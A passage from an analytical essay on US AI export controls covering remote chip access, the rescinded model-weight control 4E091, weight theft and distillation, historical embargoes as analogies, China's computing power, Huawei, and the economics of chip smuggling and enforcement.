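The act could also cover chips in American data centres, which section 744.24 does not. But the House bill defines remote access as using an item over a network from a different location. If engineers flew to Malaysia and worked inside the data centre, their use of the chips might not count as remote access, although section 744.24 would still apply to the company renting them the computing power.

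A court might never decide how far BIS's current powers go. Congress has exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency, so a data centre operator might have to break a BIS rule and then argue in its defence that BIS had no power to make it. Few companies that depend on Nvidia would take that risk.

### First reactions

Lawyers have mostly advised companies to prepare for the rule while questioning parts of it. Holland & Knight expect it to place a significant new burden on everyone from chip designers to cloud providers. The rule is already in force, though companies can send BIS comments until 19 January 2027. BIS may not be eager to defend it. The agency said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale read as a sign of disagreement within the government.

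Malaysia has to balance good relations with Washington against a large data-centre industry. After the report about the hard drives in 2025, its trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. In November 2026, shortly before the rule came out, the trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That article may be unreliable, because it also says Jensen Huang had resigned, yet he testified as Nvidia's chief executive two weeks later. If Malaysia collects this information, it could compare the chips a data centre has imported with the electricity it uses, but it would also need lists of tenants to find out how much Chinese companies rent.

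China could deter data centres from complying with American restrictions. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. In May 2025 the Chinese commerce ministry warned that companies following American guidance against using Huawei's AI chips might be breaking this law. If a provider with offices or customers in China cut off a Chinese tenant, the tenant could sue it under the same law. A provider with no business in China would have less to fear, though it might still lose its largest customers.

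## Can an export control hold model weights?

A Chinese company that loses its lease on a Malaysian data centre can keep the model it trained there, because the model is a file. An American company's best model is also a file, so it can leave the United States without a physical shipment, a freight forwarder or a customs declaration.

A model's weights are made up of learned numbers called parameters. A trillion parameters stored at eight bits each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A network link of 10 gigabits a second can transfer that file in about 13 minutes.

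A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so none of the checks on chips, including site inspections, would reveal the theft.

The losses also add up differently. Suppose a laboratory keeps copies of a model in n data centres, and each has a chance p of losing its copy in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets out is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

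If a model's weights are stored at 20 data centres, each with an independent 1 per cent risk of theft, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 18 per cent. A company with chips spread evenly over the same sites would expect to lose only 1 per cent of them. A laboratory cannot easily reduce the risk by keeping its model in one place. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in 2025 that American developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

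A single unauthorized copy of the weights therefore ends the control on that model, though whoever has the copy still needs chips to run it, and the laboratory may soon have a better model.

### Item 4E091

In January 2025 BIS added model weights to its control list as item 4E091, in the same rule that capped chip exports to most countries. The law firm Steptoe calls this the first export control on AI model weights. It applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 of them would need about 29 days to do that much work. Training DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about 3% of the threshold.

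BIS believed that no existing model had reached the threshold but expected some to do so soon, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. Sending such a model's weights anywhere in the world would have required a licence, which officials would have refused by default for most countries. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could have used an exception, but not to send weights to a country under an American arms embargo.

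BIS wanted to control weights as well as chips because weights are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's basic design, or others can work it out, but reproducing the weights requires another expensive training run. BIS also thought that sending a model abroad carried some risk of theft, even when the recipient was a vetted company in an allied country.

The control did not cover weights that anyone had published, or closed models trained with fewer operations than the largest published model. If a Chinese developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the control would no longer have covered any American model trained with 2 × 10^26, even a better one. A company could also train a published model further and keep the result secret without coming under 4E091, provided that the extra training stayed below 10^25 operations or 10 per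 cent of the total, whichever was higher.

According to Mondaq, item 4E091 also covered model weights produced abroad on chips or servers subject to American export law, which included nearly anything trained on Nvidia hardware. A Chinese company that trained a large closed model on rented chips in Malaysia would have needed an American licence to bring it to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* made helping to train such a model a red flag for cloud providers. National Law Review describes the result as an indirect restriction on renting computing power to Chinese developers, which ended with the rule. BIS has since replaced it with licensing for data centres.

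### Why the control went

No exporter ever had to comply with item 4E091, because BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department said the new requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) adds that the department found the rule too complex and harmful to diplomatic relations.

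These complaints were about the rule as a whole, and the loudest came from chipmakers and from countries that would have faced limits on chips. They are weak evidence on whether controlling weights was a good idea. The weights control seems to have been dropped mainly because it was in the same rule as the chip limits.

The control on model weights, 4E091, stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months, although the law firm Baker McKenzie told clients in 2025 that it had "effectively been removed". In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of the framework and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

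Senator Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether BIS could announce that it would ignore a rule. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the office decided the instruction not to enforce was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. BIS had not sent it. The dispute mattered much less in practice after 19 November 2026, when BIS's rule on remote access deleted 4E091 and the provision on foreign-made weights, according to Holland & Knight.

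### What law still covers weights

An unpublished American model without its own entry on the control list normally falls into a residual category called EAR99. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most countries without a licence, but not to comprehensively embargoed countries such as Iran, to most companies on the Entity List, or to anyone they know will use them for certain weapons or military-intelligence purposes. GAO notes that the Export Control Reform Act covers certain high-risk activities of American citizens and companies as well as exports. An American engineer could therefore break the law by helping with a forbidden project, even if they never sent anyone a file.

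If the Commerce Department's June 2026 claim that access to a model is an export holds up, BIS could still require a licence for a particular model even though 4E091 is no longer in force.

For digital files, export law already depends more on who can read them than on which border they cross. Since 2016, BIS has not treated sending an unclassified file as an export if the sender uses strong end-to-end encryption and does not intend to store the file in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo. Giving a forbidden party the key does require permission, but customs officers are not involved in either case.

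Trade-secret law applies to weights too. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. A company can also sue the thief if it took reasonable measures to keep the secret. But this law protects owners and does not restrict what they do with their own secrets, so only export law could stop a laboratory from selling its weights to a Chinese company.

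### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried to stop software from crossing its borders before. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting an encryption program required a licence from the State Department. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Customs agents investigated him for about three years, but prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

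The controls treated printed and electronic text differently. In 1994 the State Department decided that an engineer, Philip Karn, could export a textbook containing encryption code but not a floppy disk with the same code. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version's code and rebuilt the program from them.

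Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in California, sued the government in 1995 because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals court agreed in 1999. The appeals court withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. From January 2000 companies could export most retail encryption products of any strength after a single review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government.

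Determined users got PGP despite the encryption controls, but the controls did affect what large companies sold. Netscape's web browser came with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for most foreigners. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days using borrowed computers. For several years, ordinary users abroad had worse protection because Netscape obeyed the law. The controls became harder to defend as American firms lost sales to foreign companies' strong encryption, which the U.S. government could not restrict.

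An open-weight model spreads the way PGP did, and a ban on publishing one would probably face a challenge like Bernstein's. A court might not regard a trillion learned numbers as speech, since no person wrote them and nobody can read them. BIS avoided the question by exempting published weights.

Encryption controls failed to contain PGP, but that is weak evidence about closed model weights. PGP's author wanted people to have the program, and many people were free to share it inside the United States. A laboratory with a closed model wants to keep its weights secret, and only a few dozen employees can open the file. A First Amendment right to publish does not protect someone who steals the weights. Printing is also no longer a practical way around the law, because a one-terabyte file written out as digits and letters would fill 400 million pages at 5,000 characters a page.

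### Theft

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways an attacker might get at weights. It proposed five levels of security, defined by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 5 should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The researchers thought reaching level 5 would take years and government help.

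In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable model. One required two people to approve access to the weights. Another limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them, to give staff more time to notice a theft. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second, but about nine days at 10 megabits a second. A patient thief could still send the file in pieces or compress it first. Anthropic said its security standard was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state programmes aimed specifically at the company, which are the attackers that matter most for an export control on weights.

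Weights have leaked before, though the well-documented cases involve smaller or older models. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week anyone could download it. A year later the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. In both cases the developer had handed over the file and, like chip sellers, relied on the recipient's promise not to pass it on, so the leak required no break-in.

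The clearest recent case of an insider working for China's benefit is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a San Francisco jury convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres, not model weights, while building ties with Chinese technology companies. If one employee could take that much over about a year, another might be able to take a model, although laboratories usually guard weights more closely than design documents.

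By early 2026 no leading American laboratory had publicly confirmed the theft of its best model's weights, but this is only weak evidence that none have been stolen. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original file in place, so the company may not notice. A foreign intelligence service would not announce the theft, and a company that discovered one would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Chip smuggling is easier to measure because it leaves customs records and involves dealers whom researchers can count.

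### Open release

Anyone in China can download an open-weight model without smuggling or espionage. This is not strictly leakage, because no prohibition applies, but it has the same effect for someone trying to keep a capability out of China.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If so, even a perfect control on closed weights would keep a given level of performance from Chinese users for only about four months. The real delay may be longer, because benchmarks may not measure abilities that matter to a military or intelligence service, and developers sometimes tune models to do well on familiar tests. Even a four-month delay can be valuable if the model is good at finding software flaws, since defenders could use the time to fix them.

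Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, so an American export control would not have kept them out of China. American companies publish weights too. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, a few weeks after the White House had called for more American open models in its AI Action Plan. The government was encouraging companies to publish models while trying to keep advanced AI from China. These aims are compatible if the published models are much weaker than the best ones, but they are only four months behind.

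### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It does not copy the teacher model's weights, and the student model is usually weaker, but the student's developer avoids some of the cost of finding out how to solve hard problems. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that training several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model, had greatly improved their reasoning.

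Laboratories object when competitors do this without permission. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still disguising its access to OpenAI's models in order to train on them. The same month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Splitting the exchanges among many accounts would have made each part less conspicuous, as landing liquor in many small boats did. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges an account, so most accounts may not have looked unusual on their own.

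The accusations are hard to check from outside because the laboratories hold the account records. Anthropic also used the episode to argue for strict chip controls, which it already supported. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, replied that Anthropic had stolen training data too. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. It may be hypocritical to complain, but its accusations could still be true. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek had said that it did not deliberately train on OpenAI's answers, though it acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained some.

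Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, questioned how much the copying had helped. He thought the roughly 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek were too few to explain much of the company's progress. DeepSeek made far more examples for itself, 800,000. Lambert's objection is much weaker for MiniMax, because Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to it.

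Item 4E091 would not have stopped distillation, because it covered a model's weights and not the text the model produces. A customer who hides its identity to get access to a model mainly breaks the laboratory's terms of service. If the Commerce Department is right that access to a model can be an export, a laboratory that unknowingly serves a Chinese customer might even be the exporter. It would argue in its defence that it did not know who the customer was, as a server builder deceived by a front company would.

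A laboratory can make distillation harder by checking who its customers are, watching for groups of accounts that behave alike and showing less of the model's reasoning, but it cannot prevent distillation completely while it sells the model's answers to the public.

### Security or liability?

In all three cases a border check would come too late or cover the wrong thing. Whether weights get out depends mostly on how well the laboratory guards them, whether it publishes them and whom it accepts as a customer.

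One objection is that the laboratory makes these decisions under the law. A company with offices, investors and government contracts can't ignore a ban as a front company can. Such companies may follow export rules even when they lose sales by doing so, as Netscape did when it exported a weaker browser. Legal liability is probably quite effective at preventing an open sale of weights to a forbidden buyer.

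4E091 itself may not have been needed for this. In September 2025, four months after BIS said it would not enforce the item, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, even those based outside China, citing legal and security risks. Other laws may have influenced that decision, but a laboratory also has a strong commercial reason not to give its most valuable product to a competitor.

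Commercial interest does less to ensure good security, because the laboratory bears only part of the cost of a theft. Suppose a theft would cost the laboratory $2 billion and everyone else $10 billion, and that spending another $500 million on security would reduce the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. The laboratory would save only $200 million on average, so it would not buy the protection. The average saving for everyone, including the laboratory, would be $1.2 billion, more than twice the price of the protection.

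The government can close that gap by making laboratories liable for poor security or by setting security standards for them. Penalising companies for thefts could backfire by leading them to hide the thefts, so required standards with regular inspections seem safer. The 2025 framework included a version of such standards. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it was meant to let companies store the most advanced American weights abroad only under strict security conditions. If enforced, those conditions might have done more good than the licence requirement.

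An export control generally applies to weights only when someone sends them abroad or shares them with a foreigner. It does not set security standards for a laboratory's domestic data centre, where an intruder could copy the weights.

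## Can a leaky prohibition still do its job?

With chips, unlike model weights, the number that leaks matters, because a country with a million chips can do far more than one with ten thousand. A ban on chips can therefore leak and still achieve something, depending on the government's goal.

Some bans are meant to keep a product out of a country entirely, while others are meant to make a rival wait, pay more or manage with less, or to press its government for a concession. Suppose a country wants 10,000 machine tools but only 1,000 a year get past a ban. A shipyard that needs only eight, as in the Toshiba case, may lose nothing. But the country will need ten years to equip all its factories, and if smugglers charge double, the same money will buy half as many tools.

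### An embargo that hardly leaked

Jefferson's embargo failed even though it stopped most of the trade. Smugglers crossed Lake Champlain, but Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, doubts they carried very much. The tonnage of American ships entering British ports fell by 80 per cent in 1808. Exports of American goods fell from $48.7 million to $9.4 million, and the second figure includes three months before the embargo began.

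Irwin used prices to estimate what this cost Americans. Import prices rose by about a third and export prices fell by 27 per cent. At those prices, the goods that Americans imported for their own use in 1807 would have cost about $113 million, while their exports and shipping would have earned only $66 million, a gap of $47 million. Irwin subtracted about $9 million for customs revenue and transfers from abroad, and nearly $5 million because farmers, manufacturers and consumers could partly adapt. That left a loss of $33 million, or about 5 per cent of national output.

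The allowance for adapting is partly a guess, since nobody recorded what Americans consumed, but other guesses still give results between 4.2 and 5.5 per cent. Other methods give a wider range. Irwin's 2001 draft put the cost at 8 per cent, and Esposito's *Estimating the welfare costs of autarky* puts it at 2.8 to 8.1 per cent of real income.

Britain did not change its policy towards neutral ships. The House of Representatives had approved the embargo by 82 votes to 45 in December 1807, but in February 1809 it voted 82 to 33 against keeping it. More customs officers on Lake Champlain would not have helped, because Britain was willing to bear its losses for longer than Americans were willing to bear theirs.

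### What the Union blockade kept out

The blockade of the Confederacy leaked much more. About 600,000 small arms got through, according to American Heritage. Steamers also took more cotton out each year, from 43,550 bales in 1862 to 159,288 in 1864, according to the rough figures in *Cotton Through the Blockade*. Anyone counting only successful voyages would have thought the blockade was getting weaker.

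But according to Citizendium's *Union Blockade*, the South had exported about 10 million bales in the three years before the war, so even the 1864 figure was only about 5 per cent of a normal year's exports. The navy caused only part of the fall. The Lowcountry Digital History Initiative attributes the collapse in British supplies in 1861 to both the blockade and the Confederacy's own cotton embargo.

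Prices are better evidence for the later years, when the Confederacy badly wanted to sell. A pound of cotton normally cost one or two cents more in New York than in a Southern port. By the middle of the war the gap was twenty cents or more, according to Essential Civil War Curriculum. That money, at least $80 on a 400-pound bale, covered shipping, losses and the runners' profits instead of going to the planter or the Confederate treasury.

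Historians disagree about how much the blockade mattered. Sceptics point out that the South never lost a major battle for lack of arms. American Heritage blames the South's severe shortages on its failing land transport and on Union military action, not on the blockade. But the blockade may have helped ruin the railways. Coastal ships could no longer carry grain, so trains had to, and the South could not easily import iron to repair the tracks. The economic historian David Surdam makes this argument in a book. In *Review of Northern Naval Superiority*, Hummel (2004) finds the book persuasive on transport but overstated elsewhere. He doubts that even unrestricted cotton sales would have paid for both the railways and a navy to match the Union's. He also objects that Surdam credits the blockade with operations such as the capture of New Orleans, which the Union would have undertaken anyway.

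The blockade also kept out some goods more effectively than others. The economists Mark Thornton and Robert Ekelund argue that it made silk more profitable to import than iron or machinery, according to FEE, a free-market think tank. A reviewer for Mises Wire agrees that runners preferred light, valuable cargo, but doubts that the economists' comparison of coffee prices with those of sugar and molasses proves it. If Thornton and Ekelund are right, the blockade worked fairly well against rails but poorly against rifles.

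### Drinking under Prohibition

No official statistics recorded illegal drinking, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated it from deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that drinking fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then climbed back to 60 or 70 per cent within several years. Smugglers, distillers and bar owners needed time to build a new industry. Data from the first year alone would therefore have made the ban look much more effective than it proved to be.

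Americans drank about as much just after Prohibition ended as in its last years. This suggests that the ban was doing little by then, although the Depression had also left people with less money for alcohol. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had a modest overall effect on drinking and might even have increased it. But Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, estimated that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis, a liver disease often caused by heavy drinking, by 10 to 20 per cent. If so, the ban saved lives even though it fell far short of eliminating alcohol.

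Much of the alcohol came from American stills and cellars rather than from Rum Row. The chip controls face a similar problem, because Chinese companies can make some of what they are not allowed to buy.

### How much computing power does China have?

The case for the chip controls is mainly about scale. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, researchers, algorithms and electricity, which would leave chips as the one American advantage. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that without exports or smuggling the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. The higher figure applies if developers make full use of the 4-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's newest chips.

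The gap is smaller if older, smuggled and rented chips count too. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is 14 per cent of the roughly 20 million in the world. But the version of that estimate based on China's workloads may be too high, because it allows for idle chips twice. It starts with the chips running models at any moment, about 237,000 H100-equivalents, and raises this to 431,000 because a working data centre always has some chips idle. It then adds 128,000 for training and multiplies the total by five, assuming that only a fifth of all China's chips are in use at any moment. Training uses an average of about 34,000 chips over the year, so about 271,000 are busy at once. Multiplying that by five, which allows for idle chips only once, gives about 1.4 million.

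ChinaTalk concludes that China may have plenty of computing power for running AI models but not enough for training the next generation, which needs the best chips. A large training run needs thousands of these chips in one place, and mixing different types wastes money because the faster chips often have to wait for the slower ones. One Chinese dealer described orders of 300 chips, and a developer would need more than 300 orders of that size to collect 100,000. A large corporate buyer could collect them much faster. The Super Micro defendants allegedly sent China around 14,500 chips in three weeks, and seven batches of that size would total just over 100,000.

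### Why are Chinese models so close?

Jensen Huang told reporters in December 2025 that the restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). Nvidia would profit if Congress believed him, but the quality of Chinese models supports his view. McGuire reports that the computing power used to train leading models has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. A developer with a quarter of its rival's computing power should therefore be about a year behind. Yet the best open models, many of them Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026.

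Chips could still matter even if Chinese models perform well. Chinese developers may have put a larger share of their chips into a few important models, found more efficient methods, or trained their models on American models' answers. Benchmarks may also miss weaknesses in the Chinese models. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 per cent of them on Western hardware. Many of those chips were legal, such as the H800s that DeepSeek used. A good Chinese model may therefore show that the early controls were too loose, rather than that stricter ones would fail.

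According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its main constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. That counts against Huang's argument, though a company may also use a chip shortage as an excuse.

The most useful evidence on this question would be complete records of the chip-hours used to develop the best Chinese and American models, including failed experiments. If Chinese developers matched American ones with a quarter of the chip-hours, the controls would have done little to hold them back. If they used almost as many chip-hours as the Americans, they must have got the chips somehow, and the debate would return to leakage.

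### Can Huawei fill the gap?

Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and aimed for 400,000 chips in 2025. McGuire assumed it would make 800,000 in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even with that output, Huawei's chips would provide only about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The percentage falls because Nvidia's production and performance are growing faster. McGuire left out both China's other chip makers and Nvidia's American competitors.

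The main obstacle is manufacturing, because Western and allied export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's chips, reportedly gets fewer than half of its advanced chips to work, against about 90 per cent at Taiwan's TSMC, according to Blablová and Rahman. Huawei's own plans also show slow progress. McGuire notes that the chips Huawei planned for 2026 had a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the 910C it already sold.

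Some of Huawei's growth came from leakage. Despite the controls, front companies got TSMC to make two to three million Ascend dies, the main pieces of silicon in the chips. Huawei may therefore have had a stockpile of dies that made SMIC look more productive than it was. Engineers could check by opening recently made Ascend chips and identifying which factory produced the silicon.

A stronger argument against the controls is that they give Huawei customers. Chinese developers have long preferred Nvidia partly because its software is reliable, while Huawei's crashes often and has poor documentation. When they can't get Nvidia chips, they have to make Huawei's work. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu and Tencent to help move their programs to its chips, and each problem they fix makes the next customer easier to win. By this account, the controls help the United States for a few years but leave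 it with a stronger competitor.

IFP replies that Beijing would support Huawei anyway. China's national AI plan named hardware as a weakness in 2017, five years before the American controls. But subsidizing Huawei is different from giving it a captive market, because a state can pay for a factory more easily than it can persuade programmers to use bad software. One way to separate the two effects would be to see whether Chinese companies choose American or Chinese chips when both are freely on sale. That has rarely been possible since 2022, because Washington has restricted sales and Beijing has often discouraged the ones it allowed.

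### Selling chips instead of chasing them

A government can also reduce smuggling by allowing the sale. The buyer gets a warranty and technical support, the smuggler loses a customer, and licensing officials learn where the chips went. The United States has tried this twice, first with Nvidia's H20 chip and then with its H200.

The Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, which froze Nvidia's orders from China. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion. Huang lobbied President Trump in person, and in July Nvidia said it would get licences. In August the White House agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese regulators then stopped companies from buying the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another Nvidia chip with reduced performance. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October.

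McGuire thought Beijing was almost certainly refusing the H20 to get something better. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration offered the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. If McGuire was right, Beijing should have welcomed it, but Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had orders not to let H200s in. Beijing approved some purchases later that month. In February Nvidia said it had not yet earned any revenue from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would admit the chips. These events fit better with Beijing wanting to protect Huawei while letting China's best AI companies buy the chips they cannot do without. Beijing may also have been bargaining for Nvidia's newer chips.

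The H200 would have changed the balance more than the H20. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029. But he wrote before BIS capped sales to China at half of what the seller ships to American customers. Under the cap, Nvidia could export three million only if Americans bought six million, more than all the AI chips it made in 2025. IFP estimated that unrestricted sales would cut the American advantage in new computing power to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, but the cap makes those estimates out of date too.

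Lawful H200s could have drawn buyers away from smugglers, depending on how developers train their models. IFP estimates that for training, an H200 provides about 70 per cent as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's B300 at its normal price. A smuggled B300 provides 67 per cent at 1.5 times the normal price and 50 per cent at twice the price, so a cautious buyer would choose the H200. But if developers learn to train with 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 cannot do, the H200's figure falls to 20 per cent, and even a smuggled B300 at twice the normal price is the better buy.

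Smuggling continued after the approval. Malaysian officers seized servers in June and October 2026, and the chips that turned up at China Telecom and in Shanghai were Blackwells, which remained banned. This doesn't show that lawful sales fail to reduce smuggling, since H200s had hardly begun to arrive by February. The evidence from spring 2025 is also inconclusive. Many of the smuggled chips that the Financial Times traced to the H20 freeze were B200s, which are so much better than H20s that buyers might have wanted them even without the freeze.

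Lawful sales can also reduce smuggling while defeating the ban's purpose of limiting the scale of Chinese AI. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers brought 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. If a million lawful H200s a year replaced all of them, China would still end up with about half a million more chips a year.

### What has Nvidia lost?

Before the controls, China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 90 per cent to 50 per cent. In October he said it was zero. Senator Mike Rounds repeated in December that Nvidia was not selling chips in China.

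Other figures are hard to reconcile with such a fast collapse. Blablová and Rahman put lawful deliveries of Nvidia chips in 2024 at about a million, five times Huawei's production of the 910B. Chinese manufacturers other than Huawei would have had to sell another 800,000 chips to cut Nvidia's share to half. Huang may have been measuring revenue instead of chips, or only the first months of 2025.

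Even if his figure of zero is right for Nvidia's sales, it can mislead about China's supply, because a server that Nvidia's partners sell to a Malaysian company counts as a Malaysian sale even if it is in Shenzhen a month later. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performed about 60 per cent as well as an H100, so 400,000 of them would equal 240,000 H100s. Epoch's central estimate of smuggled chips for the same year is twice that. Nvidia may therefore have been a larger source of new computing power in China than Huawei, even if it had no lawful customers left there by late 2025. A survey of the chips installed in Chinese data centres would give a much better figure than either company's accounts.

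The lost sales also cost Nvidia less than they would cost a company with unsold stock. American customers were buying nearly every chip it could make, and IFP points out that H200s for China would use some of the same memory and packaging capacity as chips for the United States and its allies. The H20 was an exception, because Nvidia had already made those chips for China and had few other buyers. If demand elsewhere weakens, the controls will cost Nvidia more, and American opposition to them will probably grow, as opposition to Jefferson's embargo did.

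### What enforcement would have to achieve

The controls also create a business for smugglers, because smuggled chips can resell in China at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The break-even formula for small boats gives the share of shipments officials would need to stop to make smuggling unprofitable. If the chips cost 100, shipping, false papers and the front company might add 10. A front company with few assets might lose another 10 if officers seize the goods. When the chips resell at 1.5 times their price, smuggling is then profitable on average as long as the chance of seizure is below 40/160, or 25 per cent. When they resell at twice their price, the limit is 90/210, or 43 per cent. If officials could also collect a penalty of twice the chips' value, the extra loss would be about 200, and the limits would fall to 11 and 23 per cent.

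Officials would have to make those seizures before the smuggler gets paid, but most of the large cases came to light afterwards. Suppose officials never seize a shipment but later catch a quarter of the smugglers, in line with Epoch's median guess. They would then have to collect an average of 160 from each smuggler they caught to make the trade unprofitable at the lower resale price, and 360 at the higher one. BIS could collect that much from a server builder or a cloud company, but rarely from a small reseller. Prison may deter the people involved even when a fine would not.

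Dealers' prices could show which policies are working, but only if someone also tracked how many chips the dealers sold. A high price may mean smugglers run large risks, or that a few of them are making large profits. If better enforcement were stopping shipments, prices should rise while sales fall. If lawful H200s were replacing smuggled ones, both should fall. If smugglers had found an easier route, prices would fall while sales rose.
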